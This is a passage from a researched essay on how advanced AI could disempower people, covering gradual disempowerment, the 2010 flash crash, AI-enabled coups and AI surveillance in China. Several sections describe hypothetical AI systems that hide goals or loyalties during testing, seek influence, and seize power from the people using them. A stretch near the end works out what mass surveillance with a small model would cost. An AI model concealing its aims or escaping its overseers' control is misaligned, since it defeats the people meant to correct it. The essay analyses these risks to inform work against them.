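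*AI as social technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that markets, bureaucracies and current AI all lack anything that could reasonably count as intention. The 2025 article claims that more data and computing power will not turn large models into agents, but developers have since built agents out of such models, and OpenAI's agents pursued projects for days in July 2026. The comparison with markets doesn't depend on that claim, because a bureaucracy can ruin someone's life through a badly defined category whether or not it counts as an agent.

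### What a company still needs people for

Stross's comparison leaves out a corporation's dependence on people. Someone has to pack its boxes and sign its contracts, so many different people have a chance to restrain it.

| Whom the company needs | How they can restrain it | What full automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | They can strike, refuse an order or report a crime. | A harmful business could get competent labour as easily as any other. |
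| Managers | They can reject a profitable plan as wrong, and can go to prison. | Software would take most decisions, too fast for a board to review. |
| Customers | They can stop buying. | Households without wages would buy less, and automated firms would buy more. |
| Courts and regulators | They can fine the company or close it. | They would keep their powers, but would have far more decisions to follow. |

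These restraints often fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Tobacco companies had human workers and managers all that time. Still, the public learned what the industry had known largely because insiders leaked documents and courts ordered companies to release more. A company with no human insiders would have nobody to leak documents, unless its software leaked them.

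In a fully automated firm, as the term is used here, people may own the shares and sit on the board, but software does the work and makes the ordinary decisions. An economy of such firms could survive the loss of most consumer spending, because the firms could sell to one another. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that pay for labour has taken about 60% of national income for over a century. If wages vanished and nothing replaced them, most of that spending would vanish too. But a mine would still need machines, a machine maker would still need metal, and both would still need electricity, so they could keep trading while the share of output that reaches households shrinks.

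### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Simple programs have already produced a result that none of their owners wanted. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate American futures and share trading, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

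At 14:32 New York time, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable in a calm market, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the investment company's program sold faster, although there were no more real buyers than before. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000,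 its sales rose from 900 a minute to 4,500. The whole order took about 20 minutes, while an earlier order of the same size had taken more than five hours.

Many other firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, which protected each firm but left the market with even fewer buyers. A few shares then sold for a cent, and others for $100,000.

At least one trader did act with bad intent. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, but he was trying to profit from small price movements and had no reason to want a crash.

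The market recovered for reasons that might not apply elsewhere. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds at 14:45:28, and prices began to rise soon after trading resumed. Investors still had their own idea of what a company was worth, and enough money to buy its shares when they were far too cheap. The exchanges had records of every trade and the authority to cancel the worst, and they cancelled more than 20,000. Few people stood to gain if the false prices remained. Nobody needed to understand the crash to reverse it, and the official explanation took almost five months.

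A slower loss of control could lack all of these advantages. There might be no sudden drop to trigger a pause, and after 20 years of change nobody could cancel the transactions and go back. Many people would also have grown rich from the change and would defend it.

### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described such a slow failure in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He argued that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, someone can try many messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but they can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because the result is too hard to measure. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue easy-to-measure goals and hard-to-measure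 ones.

Police forces could reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints. Companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. At first people would notice such abuses and choose better measures. As the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to design the measures and check the results, and that AI would also be working towards something easy to measure. Investors in ever more profitable companies might try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

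Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Educated people would reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

The later part of his essay describes a different danger, that training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. These would behave well as long as good behaviour gained them more influence. During a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems might fail together, and the influence-seeking ones would stop cooperating. Or an automated army might one day ignore a general's order. In these stories some parts of the system do seek control. Even the slow version assumes that developers have failed to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend.

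### Production that continues whoever runs it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, looked for a cause of people losing control that did not depend on any particular system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that continues no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

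His main example is a "production web" of automated companies, which forms as follows:

1. Software learns to advise managers, then to do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Largely automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing find it faster to trade with one another than with companies run by people. Eventually they can supply all of one another's needs.
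3. They sell people cheap goods in great quantities. Courts find it hard to identify any harm, because consumers appear to be better off.
4. Boards and governments can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time they are sure, the companies are too well defended, and too necessary for daily life, to shut down.
5. The companies use up farmland, clean water and other things that people need and machines do not.

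Critch then retells the story with changes, such as software replacing engineers before managers, or banks automating themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. The ending stays the same because competition still rewards whoever produces fastest. Fixing one company's software would do little if a rival took over its business. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safe.

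This is a story, and changing its details does not test whether the ending is likely. The ending also depends heavily on the fourth step, and companies that had only followed market incentives would not necessarily defend themselves against their own shareholders. In a faster version, automated organisations plant news stories to win business, and armed drones pressure heads of state to accept a deal. By then the machines are seizing power in the ordinary sense. The early steps are a more convincing account of control that nobody sought.

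#### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Some arithmetic shows how strongly competition could favour delegation. Suppose firms that hand their decisions to AI start with 10% of a market, so that they are one-ninth the size of all the other firms together. If they grow by a fraction g faster than the others each year, the ratio between the two groups is multiplied by 1 + g every year. They hold half the market after t years, when

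(1 + g)ᵗ = 9, so t = ln 9 / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth advantage | Years to reach 50% of the market | Years to reach 90% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2,200 | about 4,400 | about 6,800 |
| 1% | 221 | 442 | 683 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 139 |
| 20% | 12 | 24 | 37 |

The other firms need not shrink as their share falls from 90% to 50% over 45 years. If they grow by 2% a year, they end up 2.4 times their original size, and a manager at one of them might never have a bad year.

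The calculation assumes that the delegating firms' advantage stays constant and that no firm starts or stops delegating. The shift would be faster if firms imitated successful rivals, and slower if customers preferred to deal with people. More importantly, a firm's market share does not determine who benefits from the firm. The delegating firms could hold 99% of the market and still pay all their profits to human shareholders, who could vote to change course. An argument that market share leads to disempowerment must therefore include a reason why people would also lose their influence over these firms.

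### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They argue that AI could weaken it gradually, even without a sudden jump in ability or AI systems that seek power.

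Employers have reasons to automate besides competition. They have to pay a minimum wage, payroll taxes and the cost of safety rules for a human worker, but few such costs apply to software. Also, if students and companies think that AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skills for that job, which makes replacement more likely. People might remain comfortable while their share of economic decisions falls, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, automated firms outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

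Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could let harmful ideas spread without human followers. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. That could change if AI systems write, select and even read much of what a society produces. Their example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and online posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of instructions could then make another company's model imitate it. But Sydney did little harm and spread mainly because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that harmful ideas could spread without people.

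States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has often encouraged governments to educate people and give them political rights, citing South Korea and Taiwan. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that was funded by the profits of AI companies and had automated its offices would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if it held elections on time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario, set around 2049, in which representatives approve recommendations from systems that no human can understand. Opposition is legal, but opponents cannot understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

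People normally use one of these systems to correct another, for example by passing a law when a market does harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the systems can also work against people. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control to AI and dies out as a result, in addition to other risks from AI. That estimate is a personal judgement, and no calculation in their paper supports it.

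### How capable the systems would have to be

The full argument requires very capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI becomes a better substitute for people across nearly all mental work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and its chain of events also starts with "AIs with general capabilities". Sub-human systems do not fit this description. As long as firms need people to catch errors and handle unusual cases, those people can demand wages and threaten to strike. Their position might even improve for a time. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

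Progress might also stall before that point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while a tenth of necessary work still needed people, those people could halt production by refusing to work.

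*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people could lose some influence before they compete with independent AI agents, because they will probably compete first with teams of people and AI. If the people in such a team let the assistant shape their judgements, the team's work may reflect values they would not otherwise have chosen. If these teams are also cheaper or faster than people working alone, more of the economy and culture would drift towards those values, even though people would still hold the jobs.

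Sub-human AI could therefore bring about the milder changes that Christiano describes, such as institutions improving their statistics in ways that harm the public. Making people unnecessary would require either AI as capable as they are or a patchwork AGI whose component systems make up for one another's weaknesses.

### Advisers that work for people

If AI becomes that capable, it might also help people keep control. Christiano himself raised this objection in an online exchange with Critch. He argued that a company run by AI that served its shareholders could automate, trade and reinvest as fast as its rivals, and the shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. AI systems acting in their owners' interests would explain the danger to the board long before food or oxygen became scarce, and would try hard to secure supplies if shortages came. He asked at which point in the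 story the company's resources stop belonging to its shareholders.

Critch answered that the board would give up control knowingly. Meetings between the board and its AI chief executive would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to stop asking for approval. The AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but none could safely do so alone, and competition law might forbid the agreement they needed. Better advice would not solve this problem, because the boards already understand it.

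They also disagreed about how much keeping people in charge would reduce efficiency. Christiano thought the loss could be very small, as in the top row of the table, where delegating firms need about 2,200 years to take half the market. Critch thought that early in the transition, firms that ignored human values could gain a significant advantage, which would match one of the lower rows.

Neither of them measured the cost, which probably depends on the kind of control people want to keep. Requiring a person to approve every purchase would be very expensive for an automated firm. A yearly meeting at which shareholders set the firm's aims and decide how much profit to take out would cost almost nothing, and could be enough if the AI reports honestly and carries out their decisions. So Christiano's objection is strong for shareholders whose AI reliably acts in their interests, but weaker for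 people who own no shares. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, but do not explain what a delegate could offer in a negotiation if its client's work had no value.

### Owners, voters and the way back

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they routinely do so while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An airline passenger gives up control for a few hours but can still choose another airline and vote for stricter safety laws.

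*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a special type of corporation for AI agents, relies on this kind of political control. It accepts that such corporations might come to own a large part of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains, especially to those who lose their jobs. Farrell and colleagues offer some historical support, noting that libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators all arose to limit the harm from earlier social technologies. But they stress that people had to work hard to create these institutions and keep revising them.

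Christiano and Critch both reply that a country which restrains its automated firms will fall behind the others economically, and Christiano adds that it will fall behind militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano also said that people would eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything, counting AI systems as "people", would oppose undoing it. The argument about falling behind is much stronger against a single small country than against several large economies acting together. Regulation could also help without stopping automation. In the earlier calculation, a tax that cut the growth advantage of delegating firms from 20% to 5% would delay the point at which they held half the market by 33 years.

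Governments may lose interest in citizens whose work they no longer need. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI use by the number of tokens processed, and passing the law before that happens. It compares such a future state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have used oil money to provide citizens with jobs, subsidies and public services, but have given them very little power to choose who governs. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one. These cases suggest that people could be well provided for and still lose their political influence, and that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions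 a country has before the money arrives.

Redistribution would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would weaken citizens' power over the state. A government that taxes workers depends on their cooperation. If it instead collected money from AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government and have fewer means of resisting a ruler who threatened to stop the payments.

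## How could a few people use AI to disempower everyone else?

A ruler who threatens to stop people's payments, or to imprison them, needs someone to carry out the threat. So far, rulers have relied on other people, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament, but officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. The harm comes from AI systems doing what their commanders want, so it doesn't require a malfunction.

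### Why rulers need other people

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, a French essay from about 1548, La Boétie argued that real power always lies with the people, who can free themselves from a despot without violence by refusing to serve him. But anyone who refuses alone goes to prison, so people have to believe that enough others will refuse too. A ruler who prevents them from finding out what their neighbours think can therefore stay in power even if most of them hate him.

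The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, distinguished violence, which relies on weapons, from power, which comes from many people acting together. Governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, and she thought further improvements hardly changed the chances of a revolution. Those chances depend on whether soldiers are willing to use the weapons. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956, arms passed to the rebels within hours. During the French student protests of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to visit his generals and won their support with concessions, because commands would not have been enough.

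Arendt held that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers, and slave owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, relied on solidarity with one another. She allowed one possible exception, "robot soldiers", which might let one man with a push-button destroy anyone he pleased. On her argument, such machines are dangerous more because they cannot change sides than because they shoot well.

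The number of helpers a ruler needs has changed before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes research on ancient warfare which found that bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. This suggests that a technology can shift power by changing how many people an army needs, though the pattern is loose, since plenty of despots commanded infantry with iron weapons.

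### Three ways to stage a coup with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could let one person or a handful of people seize a state, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Sub-human systems do not meet this description. Davidson and colleagues note wide disagreement about whether and when AI will reach that level, though many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five to ten years. They estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run at least millions of copies, each working 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee.

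The table shows who could use each of the three methods in the report, and what would have to fail first.

| Method | Who could use it | What the AI must be able to do | Which check must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | A head of state, a senior general or the head of an AI company | Replace soldiers, officials or engineers in their daily work | Laws, courts and purchasing rules that should keep the systems from obeying one person |
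| Hidden loyalties in systems that others use | Most likely an AI company's leaders, but also an official, a senior employee or a foreign state | Conceal an aim during testing and pursue it in varied situations | Colleagues who oversee development, and outside auditors |
| Exclusive access to the strongest models | Company leaders, senior officials or a military faction with special clearances | Outperform human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy | Competition between developers, and the boards and legislatures that should control access |

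#### An obedient workforce

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to make them follow the law. But its report describes how robots could end up obeying illegal orders without anyone planning a coup. In its example, an army hurries to buy robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists on being able to give them orders as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but never decide which takes priority. Years later, the robots follow an illegal order because nobody had tested what they would do when his orders conflicted with the law.

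Writing a better rule is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may disagree about what the law requires, and a machine that obeys the law still has to choose between their interpretations. It may also have less information about current events than a human soldier does, so someone might get it to help with a coup by giving it a false account in which the coup defends the constitution.

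Human refusal is also an unreliable safeguard, but it can warn the public even when it doesn't stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him over the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and a third official then carried out the order. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they made the whole country aware of what Nixon was doing, and the outcry helped bring about his resignation the following year. Obedient software would have carried out the first order, and the public might have learned much less.

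#### Hidden loyalties

A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army or ministry that runs it while secretly working for someone else. Forethought distinguishes this from a backdoor, which makes a system take a fixed action in response to a rare trigger. A system with a hidden loyalty would advance that person's interests even in situations they had not foreseen. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered that deception basic and easy to discover. Building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model then would have taken a lot of technical work, and other staff would probably have noticed.

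This protection depends on people developing the systems. If AI systems took over most AI research, a chief executive might not need a human accomplice, and one disloyal generation of systems could help corrupt the next. Military systems built with their help might then have the same loyalty. An army would test what it bought, but its auditors might have weaker AI than the company, or no access to the training data. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection methods will also improve, so it is unclear whether hiding a loyalty will get easier or harder.

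The problem most similar to hidden loyalties is what safety researchers call scheming, in which an AI system conceals goals it acquired by accident during training. Someone plants a hidden loyalty deliberately, but the two would look much alike from outside, so research on detecting one should help with detecting the other. The exception is when the person who would have to order the search planted the loyalty.

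#### Sole use of the strongest models

Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could attempt a coup even if the army still consisted mostly of people. In one scenario Forethought describes, a president who controls the only advanced hacking systems takes over the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and using the rest. In another, a company secretly manufactures its own force. Building a private army now takes years and requires many workers who might report it, but automated factories could remove both obstacles.

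In a third scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers take control of it and use it to tell every unit simultaneously that their coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. The other soldiers see little reason to fight for a lost cause, so they stay in their barracks. The plotters exploit a weakness that also limits popular resistance. Officers, like citizens, decide what to do partly by guessing what everyone else will do, so whoever controls their information can control those guesses.

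The methods also support one another. Strategic advice from the best models could help a head of state get loyal systems into the army, and exclusive access to AI that does research could help a company's leaders hide what they had built. All of these scenarios are hypothetical. They show how a coup could work if the technology arrives, but don't measure how likely one is.

### How much of an army has to be automatic?

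A ruler might be able to do without human consent before machines have replaced every soldier. Suppose an illegal order succeeds if at least 60% of the armed forces carry it out, and that machines make up a share *a* of those forces and always obey. The share of human soldiers whose cooperation the ruler still needs is

(0.6 − a) / (1 − a)

| Machines' share of the forces | Share of human soldiers who must obey |
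|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% |

The 60% figure is arbitrary. In some past coups a few battalions were enough because they could keep other units from intervening, while in others the whole army had to help put down crowds. The calculation also assumes that every unit is equally useful and that soldiers who refuse do not fight back. It still shows why it would be a mistake to wait for complete automation before addressing the risk. With half the forces automated, a ruler who once needed a majority of soldiers could manage with the most fanatical fifth of those who remained.

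### Taking control within the law

A coup happens on a particular day, and people can recognise it and resist. An elected leader can also weaken courts, the press and the opposition over several years through mostly legal steps. Political scientists call this backsliding.

Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax office, for example, may have the right to examine anyone's accounts but only enough inspectors to examine one person in a hundred. With cheap AI labour, it could examine every opponent of the government and leave supporters alone. Each case might be sound, since most people's accounts contain some mistake, and the abuse would be in choosing whom to investigate. In the past, an official who noticed the pattern could leak it. Forethought argues that replacing such officials with obedient AI systems would be especially dangerous in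 bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission.

A leader with better AI than the opposition could similarly use it for propaganda, testing thousands of messages, tailoring them to different voters, and winning by large margins without falsifying votes. We don't know how far AI would outperform human campaigners, and voters who know that a party uses it may become harder to persuade. Surveillance doesn't require AI to outperform people, and its cost is easier to estimate.

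#### The price of reading everyone's messages

Suppose a government wants to read everything that 10 million people write, and that each person produces 7,000 tokens of text a day, or about 5,000 words. That is more than most people write, so it leaves a margin. The daily total is

10,000,000 × 7,000 = 70 billion tokens

OpenAI released its small model GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at a list price of $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Prices change often, so these figures are only a rough guide. If the model reads one person's day at a time, along with 500 tokens of instructions, and writes a 50-token verdict, the cost is as follows.

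| Item | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | 70 billion | $3,500 |
| Reading the instructions | 5 billion | $250 |
| Writing the verdicts | 0.5 billion | $200 |
| Second reading of 1% of people by a model that costs 100 times as much | 0.7 billion | $3,500 |
| Total | 76.2 billion | $7,450 |

This comes to about $2.7 million a year, or the pay of about 90 employees at $30,000 each. Even if the small model cost 20 times as much, reading the text once would cost under $26 million a year, which almost any state could afford.

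A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read 5,000 words. To read that much every day from each of 10 million people, a government would need about 417,000 readers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million. If all its full-time staff had worked those hours and done nothing but read, they could have covered about 2.2 million of those 10 million people.

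The comparison understates what the Stasi did, because its work went far beyond reading. Its informers reported conversations in kitchens and workplaces, while a language model can read only what the government can collect. The government would need companies to hand over messages, or a way around encryption, and careful opponents would stop writing things down. Stasi officers also recruited informers, broke up groups and made arrests, none of which a text classifier can do.

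Mistakes would create more work. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million people are organising against the government, and the small model flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the second reading is equally accurate and its errors are independent, about 810 organisers and 1,000 innocent people would remain. A police force could deal with a list of that length, but the real list would probably be longer because models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. A court would object to punishing 1,000 innocent people, but a dictator might not, since random arrests also frighten everyone else.

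Surveillance can do harm without any arrests. Bales points out that on one account of domination, a person with illegitimate power over others dominates them even if he never uses it. People who know the state can read every message may also stop telling one another what they think of the state. They then cannot tell how many others would join a strike, and resistance depends on knowing that.

#### Sub-human AI is enough for surveillance

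Sub-human systems are well suited to the reading task. Each text is a separate job that takes seconds, an error in one does not affect the others, and the government can tolerate many errors. The model does not need to plan, have a body or understand why the ruler wants the list. This is close to what Wiener feared in 1950, a crude machine that gives its owners more control over other people.

An officer or a civil servant has to do much more. An officer in a hostile city has to follow changing orders for weeks, deal with people trying to deceive him, and cope when equipment fails. Software can sort a benefits office's millions of routine claims, but civil servants also handle cases that fit no category. In late 2026 people still had to intervene in most of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. If an army replaced its soldiers with AI systems that needed help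 as often, it would soon have to bring the soldiers back.

A ruler could therefore use sub-human AI to find opponents long before he could use AI to replace the people who arrest them. During that period police and soldiers could still refuse orders, but the ruler could make refusal less likely by using the same surveillance to identify unreliable people early. For example, an officer who writes to a colleague that he will not fire on a crowd might lose his post before the crowd gathers.

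### Wealth that no longer depends on workers

Rulers need people's work as well as their obedience. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the position of those in charge. They warn of an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals. If AI did nearly all work, schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so leaders would have less reason to provide them.

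Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of bargaining power, but in their account the system as a whole drifts away from human control. The intelligence curse can occur while a few people remain firmly in control. Drago and Laine expect AI companies, the states that tax them, and the owners of land, energy and computing power to trade mainly with one another. Today a rich person who wants to build something has to attract talented employees, some of whom leave and become competitors. If money could buy better labour from machines, people who were already rich would be very hard to displace. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their income. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

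Income that does not depend on workers can lead to very different results. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

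Eibl and Hertog explain the difference largely by the danger of revolt. A ruler who fears an uprising spends money on the population to prevent one. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion. If they are right, a state can still treat citizens well when their labour has no value to it, as long as they can threaten it. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last under advanced AI, because the state could detect nearly every serious threat and might use cheap drones to defeat an armed uprising. Drago and Laine's economic argument therefore depends on people losing the ability to refuse, which also makes a coup easier.

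They are more hopeful about democracies, citing a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Like gradual disempowerment, the full curse requires AI far more capable than sub-human systems. It also requires robots for physical work.

### Reasons it might fail

#### Rivals have AI too

Several companies and countries develop advanced AI, so a would-be dictator may face opponents with equally good advice and defences. This is a serious obstacle to anyone who relies on exclusive access to the best AI. It would matter less if AI began to improve AI, because the leading developer might then pull far ahead. Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely if only one project is at the frontier, but still a serious risk if there are several.

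Rival AI systems protect people much less against surveillance or an obedient army. A dissident can run the same small model as the secret police, but doesn't have prisons or access to 10 million people's messages. A better chatbot also wouldn't make a robot soldier disobey. Citizens have always been less well equipped than the state, and according to Arendt, they won when the people holding the state's weapons stopped using them.

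#### Machines need people to maintain them

A tyrant who used drones would still need people to repair them, supply their parts and keep the data centres running, though the technicians may never see what the machines do. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), the political theorist Roger Berkowitz accepts that no tyrant would therefore be fully independent. But he argues that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than someone who has to arrest or shoot a protester.

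Technicians would also be fewer than soldiers, which makes them easier to watch and to pay well, but harder to replace if they strike. A bigger problem is that their strike would take effect slowly. Soldiers who refuse to fire stop an attack immediately, whereas a strike by mechanics might ground a fleet of drones only after weeks. By then the new ruler may control the courts, the banks and the mechanics' families. The need for maintenance is therefore a weak defence against a sudden coup and a better one against a long dictatorship, particularly if essential parts come from abroad. This defence would weaken further if robots could do the repairs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, although present robots cannot match people at every physical task.

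#### Many coups fail

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which (227) succeeded. Coups are rare in stable democracies, and they are dangerous for those who attempt them, so most people in a position to try never do.

These figures describe coups that needed soldiers and officers to cooperate. Some, like the one in Moscow, failed because people refused, and an obedient machine force would remove that cause. But plotters could still misjudge public opinion, foreign governments could still cut off trade, and a group that had taken the capital would still have to run the country. The historical success rate is therefore weak evidence that AI-enabled coups would either succeed or fail. Heads of state would have a strong interest in preventing some of these coups, since a general with a private army of robots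 threatens the president first, but they have less interest in limits on their own control.

#### The ruler has to trust the machines

A plotter who replaces people with AI depends on the AI doing what he wants. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup of this kind would make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power, because the plotter could not easily use people to control them at the same time. Forethought similarly says that a coup might succeed for a while, then end when deceptive AI systems seize power from the person who used them.

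This should discourage a careful plotter, but a reckless one might not believe it, and systems that hid their aims would give him no warning. He could reduce the risk by keeping human officers who can shut the machines down. But he would then depend again on people who could refuse his orders, and they could also disarm him by turning the machines off.

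## How far have people already used AI against other people?

Police, spies and propagandists already use AI against other people, mostly systems far less capable than a coup would require. In the best-documented cases, AI helped them do more of what they were already doing. Researchers know most about surveillance, because they can study government contracts and leaked official files. They know much less about propaganda, because its effects are hard to measure even when they know who produced it.

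### Surveillance and censorship in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials prevent protests. They compared records of 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

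The second finding is hard to establish because governments buy more cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, since some kinds of weather make protests more likely whatever the police have bought. Weather that usually favours protest had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition.

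This is good evidence that the purchases worked, but it does not show how much of the effect came from AI. The same governments were buying high-resolution cameras, and they already had police to act on what the cameras showed. The incidents came from news reports, so a protest that officials kept out of the news would look like one they had prevented. The purchases also helped Chinese AI companies to innovate, and MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology strengthens the government, whose spending improves the technology.

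Facial recognition did not prevent protests against covid restrictions in several Chinese cities in November 2022, but The New York Times reported that police afterwards used it, along with phone data, to find people who had taken part. A police visit a few days after a protest may keep people away from the next one.

The Chinese state has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region in western China. The authorities there combined many sources of data in one system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of the list.

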